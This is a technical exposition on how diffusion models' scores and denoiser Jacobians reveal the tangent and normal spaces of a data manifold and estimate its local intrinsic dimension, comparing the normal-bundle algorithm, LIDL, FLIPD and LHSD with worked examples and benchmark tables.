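Let x₀ be a clean input and x = x₀ + σε a noisy copy of it, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Many clean inputs could have produced the same x, and the ideal denoiser m(x) returns their average, weighted by how probable each one is. In this notation, the relation between score and denoiser given earlier is

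s(x) = (m(x) − x) / σ².

This identity, known as Tweedie's formula, holds because the noisy density is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each clean input. The log density of the Gaussian centred on y has gradient (y − x)/σ², which points from x towards y. The gradient of the mixture's log density is the average of these gradients, with the same weights as in the denoiser. If the clean inputs lie on a thin surface and x is just off it, the ones most likely to have produced x surround the nearest point of the surface. The components of the corresponding gradients along the surface largely cancel, so the average points almost straight at the surface.

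### The exact score for a flat manifold

Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction of a k-dimensional subspace and do not vary at all in the other D − k directions. Their covariance matrix is then the projector P. The noise adds σ² in every direction, so the noisy data have variance 1 + σ² along the subspace and σ² across it. The score of a Gaussian with mean zero is minus its inverse covariance times x, which gives

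s(x) = −[P/(1 + σ²) + (I − P)/σ²] x.

When σ = 0.01, a noisy copy typically has a coordinate of about 1 along a tangent direction, and the score there is also about 1. Along a normal direction the coordinate is pure noise, about 0.01, and dividing it by σ² = 0.0001 gives a score of about 100. With k = 10 tangent directions in D = 1,024 dimensions, the tangent part of the score has length √10 ≈ 3.2 and the normal part has length about 100 × √1,014 ≈ 3,200. The tangent fraction is therefore about 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a random vector.

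At a clean point on the subspace, (I − P)x is zero, so the score has no normal component. The score gives normal directions only at points slightly off the subspace, which is why the noise is essential.

### Why the normal part dominates on a curved manifold

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for curved manifolds. For a fixed point x near the manifold, let π(x) be the nearest point on the manifold. As σ falls to zero, the angle between the score at x and the vector from x to π(x) falls to zero. That vector is perpendicular to the manifold at π(x), so the ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part tends to zero.

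They assume that the data lie exactly on a compact manifold (roughly, one that is closed and bounded), and that their density along it is smooth and never zero. The point x must also be close enough to the manifold to have a single nearest point on it. The manifold's reach is the distance within which this always holds. A sphere's reach is its radius, since its centre is equally far from every point on it. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) shows that denoising is approximately projection onto the manifold when the noise is small compared with the reach.

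The proof divides the manifold into a small patch around π(x) and everything else. The Gaussian weights fall off exponentially with squared distance divided by σ², so at low noise the points outside the patch contribute almost nothing. If the patch has radius r and x is at distance h from the manifold, an arrow from x to a point in the patch has a tangent component of at most r and a normal component of at least h − r. As σ goes to zero, the ratio of the tangent part to the normal part is therefore at most r/(h − r) times the ratio of the highest to the lowest density on the manifold. Since r can be arbitrarily small, the limit is zero.

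*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) gives an approximation for the sizes of the score's tangent and normal parts at low but nonzero noise. Near the manifold, the log density of the noisy data is roughly the log density along the manifold at π(x), minus h²/(2σ²). The gradient of the first term is tangent to the manifold and does not depend on σ. The gradient of the second is normal to the manifold and has length h/σ². For a noisy copy of a clean input, h is about σ√(D − k), so the normal part grows as 1/σ, as in the flat example.

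Real data lie near a manifold rather than exactly on one. If the data have a standard deviation w in the normal directions, the flat calculation gives a coefficient of 1/(w² + σ²) instead of 1/σ², so the normal part levels off once σ falls below w. Accordingly, Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, expect data near a manifold to behave like data on it only when the noise is well above w. When Stanczuk and colleagues scattered data around a sphere, their method stayed reliable as long as the scatter was small.

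### The normal-bundle algorithm

A single score vector gives one normal direction. To find the whole normal space at an input x₀, Stanczuk and colleagues collect many:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a small σ to x₀, 4D separate times.
2. Evaluate the score at each noisy copy, and make the results the columns of a D × 4D matrix S.
3. Compute the SVD of S, sort the singular values from largest to smallest, and find the largest drop between neighbours.
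4. Count the singular values before the drop. This number estimates D − k, and the corresponding left singular vectors span the normal space. The remaining left singular vectors span the tangent space.

They used the algorithm to estimate k. We can then split a classifier's gradient g the same way as with a decoder, using these tangent vectors as the columns of U.

The flat example shows why the algorithm takes so many copies. With D = 1,024, k = 10, σ = 0.01 and 4,096 copies, random-matrix theory predicts normal singular values between about 3,200 and 9,600. One tangent singular value is around 200, because all the copies come from the same clean point and so have nearly the same tangent score. The other nine are below 1. The drop from about 3,200 to 200 clearly marks the boundary between normal and tangent directions. With only 1,024 copies, the smallest normal singular value would be about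 20, and the largest drop would no longer reliably mark the boundary.

For complicated data, the drop occurred at different places for different inputs, so Stanczuk and colleagues ran the algorithm at several inputs and kept the largest estimate of k. This is reasonable for describing a dataset, but a projector needs the right k for one particular input. The largest estimate may be too large for that input, and using it would then count some normal directions as tangent.

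Stanczuk and colleagues identify two sources of error. First, the trained network only approximates the score, although they found the method robust to small inaccuracies. Second, the noise may be too large given the manifold's curvature. The score then has a larger tangent component, and the points on the manifold nearest to the noisy copies spread over a curved region where the normal space varies. The stacked scores therefore span more than the normal space at x₀, and the method counts some tangent directions as normal.

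The second error is more serious in high dimensions than they suggest. They state that over 99% of the noisy copies lie within 3σ of x₀. This is true in one dimension, but in D dimensions the noise has length about σ√D, or 32σ when D = 1,024. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the manifold, and Roheda and colleagues give its normal component as about σ√(D − k). For a 224 × 224 colour image and σ = 0.01, the copies lie about 3.9 from the original, so the theory applies only if the manifold's reach exceeds 3.9.

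### The denoiser's Jacobian as a tangent projector

Instead of collecting scores around an input, one can differentiate the score at the input itself. In the flat case its Jacobian is the matrix −[P/(1 + σ²) + (I − P)/σ²]. With σ = 0.01, this has the eigenvalue −10,000 in each normal direction and about −1 in each tangent direction. Since the denoiser is m(x) = x + σ²s(x), its Jacobian is the identity plus σ² times the score's Jacobian, which works out as

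P/(1 + σ²) ≈ 0.9999 P.

The denoiser's Jacobian is therefore almost exactly the tangent projector. The denoiser preserves small changes to its input along the surface and removes small changes off the surface.

*Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends this to curved manifolds. For any data distribution, the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser equals the covariance of the clean inputs that could have produced x, divided by σ². Near a smooth surface, these inputs spread about σ in each tangent direction and much less in the normal ones, so the scaled covariance is close to 1 along the surface and close to 0 across it. Kharitenko and colleagues proved that at a point on the manifold the Jacobian converges to P as σ falls to zero, if the manifold is compact and both it and the data's density are smooth enough.

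The theorem bounds the error by a constant times σ|log σ|³, where the constant depends on the manifold and the density. The factor σ|log σ|³ is about 0.98 at σ = 0.01 and 0.33 at σ = 0.001. The eigenvalues of interest lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees little at practical noise levels unless the constant is small. The actual error may be much smaller, as it is in the flat case.

Roheda and colleagues bound the sensitivity that wrongly remains in normal directions, and their bound falls faster, in proportion to (σ/τ)², where τ is the reach. This is because the candidates spread by about σ along the surface, and over that distance the surface bends away from its tangent space by about σ²/τ. The variance in the normal direction is therefore about σ⁴/τ², and dividing by σ² gives (σ/τ)².

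These results also imply that the denoiser's Jacobian is best evaluated at the clean input, where it is closest to P, whereas the normal-bundle algorithm needs noisy copies. By Kharitenko and colleagues' theorem, the Jacobian at a point x off the surface instead tends to the derivative of the map from x to its nearest point on the surface. For a circle of radius 1 and a point 0.1 outside it, this derivative is the tangent projector multiplied by 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, because points on a larger circle move further than their projections. At a point 0.1 inside the circle, the factor is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

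### Projecting a gradient without building the matrix

The denoiser's Jacobian has D × D entries, but splitting a gradient requires only its product with g. Kharitenko and colleagues describe how to get this product in a single forward and backward pass:

1. Run the denoiser on x and keep the record of the computation.
2. Take the inner product of its output with g, treating g as a constant.
3. Backpropagate this single number to x.

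The result is the transposed Jacobian times g, which approximates the tangent part Pg. Subtracting it from g gives the normal part.

Kharitenko and colleagues used this product for optimisation, replacing the classifier's gradient with the gradient of a cost function. They trained a diffusion model on 20,000 random orthogonal matrices, whose manifold is known exactly, then minimised a cost over such matrices. The method found matrices with a lower cost than any in the training set, and it became more accurate as σ decreased. This is evidence that a trained network gives a usable projector, but it is indirect because an algorithm of this kind can also correct some of its errors in later steps.

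The exact score has a symmetric Jacobian, so transposing it makes no difference. A trained network's Jacobian is not exactly symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) reports that ignoring this asymmetry did not noticeably affect preliminary results with Stable Diffusion. Researchers can check the asymmetry in their own model by computing the Jacobian times g in forward mode and comparing it with the transposed product.

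The same paper also describes a test of whether a direction is tangent. The product of the score's Jacobian and a unit vector is short if the vector is tangent and long if it is normal. In the flat case, σ² times the length of this product is approximately the length of the vector's normal part.

Differentiating the score relies on accurate derivatives, whereas the normal-bundle algorithm uses only the score's values, although it needs thousands of them. Training a diffusion model minimises the average error of those values, which does not guarantee accurate derivatives, just as a surface close to the data manifold can still have the wrong tangents. Kharitenko and colleagues assume that both the denoiser and its Jacobian are accurate everywhere near the manifold, an assumption they call rather strong.

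Many diffusion models shrink the data while adding noise, so the noisy input is αx₀ + σε with α below 1. Roheda and colleagues' formula for this case implies that the denoiser's Jacobian approaches P/α at low noise. To recover P, one has to evaluate the Jacobian at αx₀ and multiply it by α.

### How the noise level decides what counts as tangent

The flat example had the same variance in every tangent direction. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024), in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, worked out the case where the variance differs between directions. If the data have variance v along a direction, the denoiser's Jacobian has the eigenvalue v/(v + σ²) there. The table gives this eigenvalue, the share of a gradient component that the product keeps:

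| Standard deviation of the data along the direction | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A direction counts as tangent when the data vary along it by much more than the noise level σ, and as normal when they vary by much less. So σ sets the cutoff, as the number of retained directions r does for a decoder. A decoder's projector keeps or drops each direction entirely, but the denoiser's Jacobian partly keeps directions along which the data vary by about σ.

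With these partial weights, the squared lengths of the two parts no longer add up to ‖g‖², as they would for a true projector. If an eigenvalue is 0.5, a gradient component of length 1 contributes 0.25 to each part, so half of its squared length is missing from the total. Inner products avoid this problem. If the denoiser's Jacobian A is symmetric, gᵀAg and gᵀ(I − A)g always add up to ‖g‖², and each component's squared length is divided between them according to its eigenvalue. Applying A twice can show whether partial weights matter for a given g. A true projector gives the same vector the second time, so a clear change means that g has large components near the threshold.

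Partial weights matter because the eigenvalues do not always fall into two separate groups. Ventura and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the score's Jacobian in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). At high noise, the spectrum was flat, and no direction stood out. At intermediate noise, gaps between groups of directions opened gradually and were mostly blurred. A single gap between tangent and normal directions became sharp only at low noise. Even for artificial data on a flat subspace, where the theory predicts identical eigenvalues in all normal directions, the trained network's eigenvalues were spread out.

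To count tangent directions, Osada proposes a sharper cutoff, a smooth filter that maps each eigenvalue λ of the negative score Jacobian to 1/(1 + (|λ|σ²/c)ᵖ). This weight is near 1 for small eigenvalues and near 0 for large ones. With c = 0.1 and p = 4, a direction whose eigenvalue is half the value 1/σ² for normal directions gets a weight of about 0.002 instead of 0.5. Osada sums these weights to estimate k, but the same filter could in principle be applied to a gradient.

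The noise level still has to put the cutoff in the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues. To check this, Osada measures the share of eigenvalues close to the cutoff at each noise level and picks a level where the share is almost zero. The share can also be almost zero when the cutoff lies beyond both groups, so one has to look at the spectrum as well.

Lowering σ further does not always improve the split, because the training set is finite. The score that fits the training images perfectly treats each one as an isolated point. At very low noise, it points to the nearest training image from every side, so every direction is normal and k is zero.

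Achilli, Ventura and colleagues observed this effect in trained networks (*Losing dimensions*, 2024). They trained models on subsets of five image datasets and estimated the manifold's dimension at a noise variance of 10⁻⁵, or σ ≈ 0.003. The estimate was stable with around 10,000 training images, fell gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets. According to their theory, the directions in which the data vary most disappear first. A split based on such a model would count the most noticeable realistic changes as off-manifold and subtler ones as on-manifold. The noise level must therefore be high enough to avoid the effect of memorised images and low enough that the manifold's curvature has little effect.

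### Tangent directions from flows

In many recent generators, a network gives a velocity at every point and noise level, and following these velocities carries a noise vector z to an image Φ(z). A diffusion model's score also defines such a deterministic flow. Nearby noise vectors usually lead to similar images, so the differences between these images are approximately tangent directions.

*GeoEdit* uses this to estimate the tangent space. It perturbs z several times with Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ = 0.2, generates an image from each perturbed vector, and subtracts the original image from each one. The estimate is the span of the leading principal components of these differences. For a real photograph, one first has to run the flow backwards to find z.

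*GeoEdit* includes a bound on the error for k₀ such differences, where k₀ is at most the manifold's dimension. The sine of the largest angle between their span and the true tangent space is at most

(1/s) × [Lρ‖Ξ‖ + Cκδ‖Ξ‖² + C′δ²‖Ξ‖³].

Here ρ is the greatest distance between a generated image and the manifold, κ measures the manifold's curvature, and Ξ is the matrix of random perturbations. The number s is the slowest rate at which any combination of the perturbations moves the image along the manifold, and L, C and C′ are constants. The first term comes from images that lie off the manifold, the second from the manifold's curvature, and the third from higher-order effects of a finite step.

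The bound shows that the estimated directions are nearly tangent, but not that they include every tangent direction. If some are missing, the normal part includes the classifier's sensitivity along them. The bound is also weakest for a complete tangent space, because s becomes small when k₀ approaches the manifold's dimension. The number of perturbations also limits how many directions the method can find. Ten perturbations can give at most nine directions, because the calculation subtracts their mean.

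In a test on points along a parabola, *GeoEdit*'s tangent line was closer to the true tangent than the leading singular vector of the denoiser's Jacobian was. The comparison was a two-dimensional plot, so it is weak evidence about images.

*How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead differentiates a flow map, a network trained to map a partly noisy input to the final image in one evaluation. If all the final images lie on the data manifold, any change in the input moves the output along the manifold. Every column of the flow map's Jacobian is then a tangent vector, and multiplying the transposed Jacobian by a gradient removes the gradient's normal part.

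Huang and colleagues describe this as projection onto the tangent space, but it is the same operation as taking a decoder's latent gradient. It removes the normal part, and the flow map can stretch or shrink the tangent part. In the flat example, the flow map scales a direction with data variance v by √(v/(v + σ²)), the square root of the denoiser's eigenvalue. At low noise, this factor is close to 1 in directions where the data vary strongly. In the weakest directions, the flow map shrinks components less than the denoiser does, keeping 10% of a component where the denoiser keeps 1%.

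A denoiser's output is a single large step along the flow, while the flow map follows the whole path, so Huang and colleagues treat the denoiser's Jacobian as the coarsest approximation to the flow map's. They also note that assuming the data lie exactly on a manifold is an idealisation, so in practice the Jacobian shrinks normal components without removing them entirely.

All flow-based estimates depend on the flow ending on the data manifold. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the standard training method, flow matching, does not guarantee this. Whether a sample approaches the manifold depends only on the normal component of its velocity, and flow matching does not require that component to point towards the manifold everywhere. If the flow ends on a different surface, its derivatives describe that surface instead of the data manifold.

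### What each method costs

The methods differ by several orders of magnitude in computation and storage. For one input and one classifier output, the main costs are:

| Method | Network evaluations | Numbers stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder Jacobian, forward mode | k passes through the decoder | D × k | Tangent space of the decoder's surface |
| Normal-bundle algorithm | 4D score evaluations, then an SVD | D × 4D | Normal and tangent spaces |
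| Denoiser Jacobian product | One forward and one backward pass | No matrix | Approximate tangent part of one gradient |
| Flow ensemble | One full generation per perturbation | D × number of perturbations | Some tangent directions |
| Flow-map Jacobian product | One forward and one backward pass | No matrix | Gradient without its normal part, rescaled |

For a CIFAR-10 image, the normal-bundle algorithm needs 12,288 score evaluations and a matrix of about 150 megabytes at 32-bit precision. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it needs about 600,000 evaluations and a matrix of about 360 gigabytes. SVD time grows with the cube of D, as Osada notes, so doubling an image's height and width multiplies that time by 64. Osada's method of counting dimensions avoids the full matrix by using only products of the Jacobian with vectors, and its computation grows in proportion to D.

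*GeoEdit* reports timings for a face generator on a single GPU. Building the tangent space took 8.4 seconds from ten perturbations and 18.9 seconds from twenty. A competing method that computes the singular vectors of the denoiser's Jacobian took 20.4 seconds. Projecting a single gradient through the denoiser requires only one forward and one backward pass, so these timings don't apply to it. Storing a tangent space is worthwhile for projecting many gradients at the same input, for example one for each of a classifier's thousand classes.

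Backpropagating through a large generator also takes a lot of memory. Huang and colleagues offer a variant of their method that saves memory by omitting the Jacobian, but it does not remove the normal part, so it cannot be used for the split.

When a generator runs diffusion on a VAE's codes, as Stable Diffusion does, the score gives normal directions in the space of codes. Splitting a classifier's gradient with respect to pixels then requires finding the tangent directions in that space, multiplying them by the decoder's Jacobian, and orthonormalizing the results. The diffusion model thus narrows the pixel directions the decoder can produce to those that come from plausible changes in the code.

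## How accurately do diffusion models estimate the manifold's local dimension?

The normal-bundle algorithm returns D singular vectors for an input, and the estimate of k determines how many of them count as tangent. This number is the rank of the projector P, so an estimate of 3,071 in 3,072 dimensions would make almost every gradient look on-manifold. The estimate also sets the chance level, √(k/D). For MNIST at its original size of 28 × 28 pixels (D = 784), published estimates of k range from 7 to 152, so the chance level ranges from 0.09 to 0.44.

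Projecting a gradient through the denoiser's Jacobian doesn't require the local dimension k as an input. However, the Jacobian's trace should be close to k, because the Jacobian approximates a projector of rank k and a projector's trace equals its rank. If the trace is far from k, multiplying by the Jacobian keeps too much or too little of a typical gradient.

The manifold's dimension can vary from input to input, so the quantity to estimate is the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the manifold's dimension near a given input.

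### What each estimator calculates

The normal-bundle estimator computes the local dimension as D minus the number of singular values before the largest drop. At least one value comes before the drop and at least one after it, so the estimate lies between 1 and D − 1 whatever the data.

LIDL, which Tempczyk and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the density of the noisy data at a clean point x. Noise of standard deviation σ spreads the data over a width of about σ in each normal direction, so the density on the manifold is proportional to 1/σ raised to the power D − k. Along the manifold, the noise only exchanges probability between neighbouring points and hardly changes the density. Taking logarithms gives

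log p_σ(x) ≈ (k − D) log σ + constant.

Tempczyk and colleagues trained a separate density model at each of several noise levels and fitted a straight line to the log density against log σ. They estimated the local dimension k by adding the ambient dimension D to the slope. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the slope because k is a small difference between two large numbers. With D = 1,024 and k = 10, the slope is −1,014, and a 1% error in it can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

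Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, replaced the line fitting with a formula for the slope at a single noise level. They derived it from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise accumulates. Their estimator, FLIPD, is

D + σ²(tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²),

where ∇s is the Jacobian of the score. At a clean input the score is short, so the last term is usually small, and the rest is exactly the trace of the denoiser's Jacobian. Kamkari and colleagues proved that the formula tends to k on flat manifolds as σ falls to zero, and they conjectured the same for curved ones.

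An exact trace takes D Jacobian products. A faster estimate averages vᵀ(∇s)v over several random vectors v, called probes, whose entries are +1 or −1. With 50 probes, FLIPD took 0.13 seconds for a 32 × 32 colour image, against 10.8 seconds for the normal-bundle estimator. For the codes of Stable Diffusion, which have 16,384 numbers, a single probe took 0.2 seconds, whereas collecting the scores for the normal-bundle estimator took 2.5 hours, not including the SVD.

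In *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) estimate the dimension from the diffusion model's training loss. They add noise σε to an input, have the network predict ε, and average the squared error over several draws of the noise. Noise along a tangent direction moves the input to another plausible input, so the network can't determine how far it moved. The best prediction is zero, which has an expected squared error of 1. Along a normal direction of an infinitely thin manifold, any displacement must be noise, so an ideal network predicts it exactly and the error is 0. The expected errors therefore add up to k, the number of tangent directions. No network can reach a lower average loss, so imperfect training raises the average estimate. The method needs no derivatives, and Yeats and colleagues used only eight noisy copies per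 input.

For an ideal denoiser, these last two methods are closely related. The denoiser's Jacobian is the scaled covariance described earlier, so its trace, averaged over the noisy data, equals the average denoising loss. Both methods therefore sum the Jacobian's eigenvalues, about D − k of which should be zero.

Osada's estimator, Local Hessian Spectral Dimension (LHSD), instead counts the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the score's Jacobian) by adding up the weights that the smooth filter described earlier gives them. If each of 3,000 normal directions contributes an error of 0.01, the plain sum is wrong by 30 dimensions, while the filtered sum is wrong by about 0.3.

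Calculating all the eigenvalues would take too long for large D, so Osada uses the Lanczos algorithm. It starts from a random vector of +1 and −1 entries and compresses the D × D matrix into a 5 × 5 one in five steps. A weighted sum of the filter's values at the small matrix's five eigenvalues then approximates the filtered sum for the full matrix. Osada averages the results over eight starting vectors, which takes 40 Jacobian products.

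### The 2022 tests of the normal-bundle estimator

Stanczuk and colleagues first tested their estimator on spheres in 100 dimensions. It gave 11 for a sphere of dimension 10 and 51 for one of dimension 50. They also used artificial 32 × 32 images, each showing k blobs of fixed position and varying width. The estimates were 12, 21 and 98 for k = 10, 20 and 100. An estimator based on distances to nearest neighbours gave only 35 to 40 for the 100 blobs.

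The true dimension of MNIST is unknown. Diffusion models gave separate estimates for each digit, ranging from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, whereas nearest-neighbour methods gave about 14 for the whole dataset. In autoencoders trained with different code lengths, the reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a length of 14 and levelled off near 152. This is evidence against 14, although it doesn't establish 152, because an autoencoder can need more latent numbers than the manifold has dimensions. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but no continuous encoder and decoder can reproduce it from a single number. This effect could account for a factor of about two, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

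Kamkari and colleagues later obtained an average estimate of about 130 for MNIST, using FLIPD with a fully connected network. The two diffusion-based methods therefore roughly agree, and the nearest-neighbour estimates are probably too low, as they were for the blobs.

The estimate for each digit was the largest over 500 images. Stanczuk and colleagues argued that curvature and score errors can make their method underestimate k, while a large overestimate is very unlikely. The method did underestimate k when they concentrated the data heavily on one part of a 10-dimensional sphere, where even the largest estimate was 7. Later tests in higher dimensions contradicted the claim about overestimates.

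### Errors in 3,072 dimensions

Osada's benchmark (ICML 2026) uses artificial data of known dimension. The flat manifolds are randomly rotated k-dimensional cubes, and the curved ones are the same cubes after five sinusoidal distortions. The "mixed" data have three separate pieces, of dimensions 10, 80 and 200. Osada trained a diffusion model on 500,000 samples of each and measured the mean absolute error of the estimates at 2,000 points. The table gives the errors for D = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. ESS is an estimator based on nearest neighbours.

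| Estimator | Flat, k = 900 | Curved, k = 900 | Flat, mixed | Curved, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal bundle | 2,171.0 | 2,171.0 | 2,949.1 | 2,985.8 |
| LIDL | 2,175.8 | 2,170.9 | 2,006.7 | 454.2 |
| FLIPD | 7.8 | 782.5 | 256.4 | 1,240.9 |
| ESS | 825.1 | 824.0 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| LHSD | 11.5 | 18.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

FLIPD was the most accurate on the flat 900-dimensional manifold, but its error was a hundred times larger on the curved one. LIDL's error of 2,175.8 is too large to come from estimates between 0 and 3,072, so some of its estimates must have fallen outside this range of possible values.

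The normal-bundle error is 2,171 on both manifolds, which is the error of an estimator that always returns D − 1 (3,071 − 900 = 2,171). Since D − 1 is the highest estimate the largest-drop rule allows, an average error of exactly 2,171 means that all 2,000 points received that estimate, provided that Osada's code follows the rule as Stanczuk and colleagues wrote it. The mixed data fit this explanation less exactly. If the three pieces have equal shares, always returning D − 1 would give an error of 2,974. The observed errors are within 1% of that, but the differences are larger than random sampling of 2,000 points would normally produce.

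Osada doesn't explain the failure, but Kamkari and colleagues had already seen something similar. In their tests, the normal-bundle estimates were almost equal to D, and the top few singular values were sometimes far larger than the rest. If the first singular value is far larger than the second, the largest drop comes right after it, so the rule counts one normal direction and D − 1 tangent directions.

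A small error in the network could cause this. In the flat example with D = 1,024, the true drop is about 3,000. If the network's error has the same size and direction at all 4,096 noisy copies, it adds up to one large singular value, and an error of about 5% of the score's length is enough to create a bigger drop than the true one. Stanczuk and colleagues found their method robust to errors of up to half the score's length, but they simulated these with random Gaussian noise, which spreads over all directions.

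Kamkari and colleagues proposed fixing the normal-bundle method by counting the singular values above a threshold, varying the threshold, and looking for a range over which the count stays the same. For 5-dimensional Gaussian data in 10 dimensions, this cut the error from 5.0 to 0.005. It helped in most of their tests, though FLIPD remained more accurate in many of them.

LHSD has a large advantage in the table, even though Osada gave its rivals, FLIPD and the normal-bundle estimator, the noise levels that worked best for them. Finding those levels requires knowing the true dimension k. For LHSD, Osada chose the noise level with the eigenvalue check described earlier, which doesn't require knowing k. Training on 50,000 samples instead of 500,000 raised LHSD's error only slightly, from 6.9 to 7.5 on curved mixed data with D = 1,024.

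On the curved 900-dimensional manifold, LHSD's error rose from 18.8 with five Lanczos steps to 36.4 with ten and 40.4 with twenty, although more steps should approximate the filtered sum better. Osada suggests that rounding errors are the cause. The filtered sum itself may also be off by about 40, and errors may have happened to cancel at five steps. Even an error of 40 is less than 5% of 900. It is less certain whether the result carries over to photographs, because all the artificial manifolds had a clear gap between tangent and normal eigenvalues, and natural images may not.

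### Data with thickness

Yeats and colleagues model the scatter of real data around a manifold as Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every normal direction, and call s the thickness of the data. They assume that σ is much smaller than both the manifold's radius of curvature and the distance over which the density changes. The average denoising loss is then at least

k + (D − k) · s² / (σ² + s²).

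The fraction is the denoiser's eigenvalue in a direction along which the data have variance s², as in the flat case. Each of the D − k normal directions therefore contributes a small part of a dimension. Yeats and colleagues derive the same lower bound for the average of FLIPD over noisy data.

With D = 3,072, k = 50 and s = 0.001, the second term at σ = 0.01 is 3,022 × 0.0099 ≈ 30, so the estimate is about 80 instead of 50. A thickness of s = 0.001 is about what rounding to 256 brightness levels adds when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows how many spurious dimensions the bound adds at other noise levels, and how many remain after applying Osada's filter (with c = 0.1 and p = 4) to the same eigenvalues.

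| Noise level σ | Added to the denoising loss | Added after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,511 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 2,992 | 3,022 |

The filter works at noise levels as low as the data's thickness. Well below that, every method estimates a dimension of roughly D, because the data fill the whole space at that scale. Raising the noise reduces the number of spurious dimensions, but a large σ violates the curvature assumption and removes tangent directions along which the data vary little.

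Both effects appear in large image generators. Yeats and colleagues generated images of cats with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and estimated the dimension of the images' latent codes. At low noise, the estimates included most of the code space's 16,384 dimensions, and at high noise they fell to about zero. With the older Stable Diffusion 2, FLIPD gave negative dimensions at high noise. An estimate of k for a photograph therefore means little without its noise level, and the projector should use the same noise level as the estimate.

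### Network architecture and noise level

Different diffusion networks trained on the same data can give different estimates. Yeats and colleagues tested a transformer, which processes the input in patches, and a fully connected network with skip connections. They trained both on 2,000 points from each of five manifolds, with k between 16 and 128 and D between 64 and 256. The table gives the average absolute error over the five manifolds.

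| Network | Noise level σ | Denoising loss | FLIPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.01 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Transformer | 0.02 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Transformer | 0.05 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Fully connected | 0.02 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Fully connected | 0.05 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

The denoising loss had the lower average error in every row, and both methods did best at the highest of the three noise levels with both networks. Errors varied widely between manifolds, however. At σ = 0.05, the denoising loss was off by 4.2 with the transformer and by about 29 with the fully connected network on a Clifford torus (a product of circles) with k = 32. On the 128-dimensional manifold, the error was 4.5 with the transformer and 0.4 with the fully connected network.

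An absolute error of 29 on a 32-dimensional torus could mean an estimate of 61 or of 3, and both have plausible causes. A product of 32 circles lies in a flat 64-dimensional subspace, so a network that learned the subspace but not the circles would give an estimate of about 64, and the projector would include normal directions in the tangent space. A network that memorised its 2,000 training points would give an estimate near zero, and the projector would leave out nearly all the tangent directions.

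Kamkari and colleagues found the same dependence on images. To choose a noise level, they calculated FLIPD at 50 levels and looked for a "knee", the point where the curve bends sharply and then levels off. This worked with fully connected networks, but those could not generate good samples of more complex images. With U-Nets, the convolutional networks that usually generate images, the knees no longer gave sensible dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues call this instability surprising and list it as a limitation.

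The estimates still rank images sensibly. FLIPD's rank correlation with the size of the compressed PNG file was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four image datasets. On artificial mixtures with fully connected networks, FLIPD always ordered the mixture's pieces correctly by dimension, even when its estimates were off by 14 on average. A correct order is useful for comparing the complexity of images, but building a projector requires the dimension itself.

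The choice of network may also explain part of FLIPD's poor results in Osada's benchmark. On flat mixed data with pieces of dimension 10, 80 and 200, Kamkari and colleagues measured an error of 14.3 for FLIPD in 800 dimensions with a fully connected network, while Osada measured 86.0 in 1,024 dimensions with a U-Net. A U-Net relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, which randomly rotated coordinates lack. However, LHSD used the same U-Nets and had an error of 3.5.

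Random probes also expose the network's errors. Osada tested FLIPD on small shapes of dimension 1 to 3 embedded in the 784-dimensional space of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Replacing the exact trace with eight probes cut the running time from about 120 seconds to 1.3, but the error rose above 12.9. Osada attributes the rise to the size of the normal eigenvalues, but with probes of +1 and −1 entries, size alone can't explain it. If all the normal eigenvalues were equal, they would add the same constant to every probe, and the variance would depend only on the few tangent directions. The trained network's normal eigenvalues must therefore have been unequal, or its Jacobian must have contained other errors. With two Lanczos steps, LHSD took about 0.5 seconds and its error stayed below 0.7.

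### Data made of pieces of different dimension

If a dataset consists of several manifolds with different dimensions, as the estimates for different MNIST digits suggest, no single rank is right for every input. In Osada's mixture, the average dimension is 97, which doesn't match any of the three manifolds' dimensions.

The estimators handle data made up of pieces with different dimensions by treating each input separately. Stanczuk and colleagues placed spheres of dimension 10 and 30 in the same 100-dimensional space and estimated their dimensions as 10 and 31. Yeats and colleagues explain that the denoising loss averaged over a dataset is at least the average dimension of the pieces, while an ideal network's loss at a single input equals the dimension of the piece containing it. Stanczuk and colleagues point out that taking the largest estimate over many inputs makes sense only if the data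 form one connected manifold.

The estimate also depends on the noise level. Kamkari and colleagues trained a model on points from a thin torus, which is two-dimensional, and from a circle running through the middle of its tube. At low noise, FLIPD estimated a dimension of 2 for the torus and 1 for the circle. At high noise, it estimated 1 for both, because noise wider than the tube makes the torus resemble a circle.

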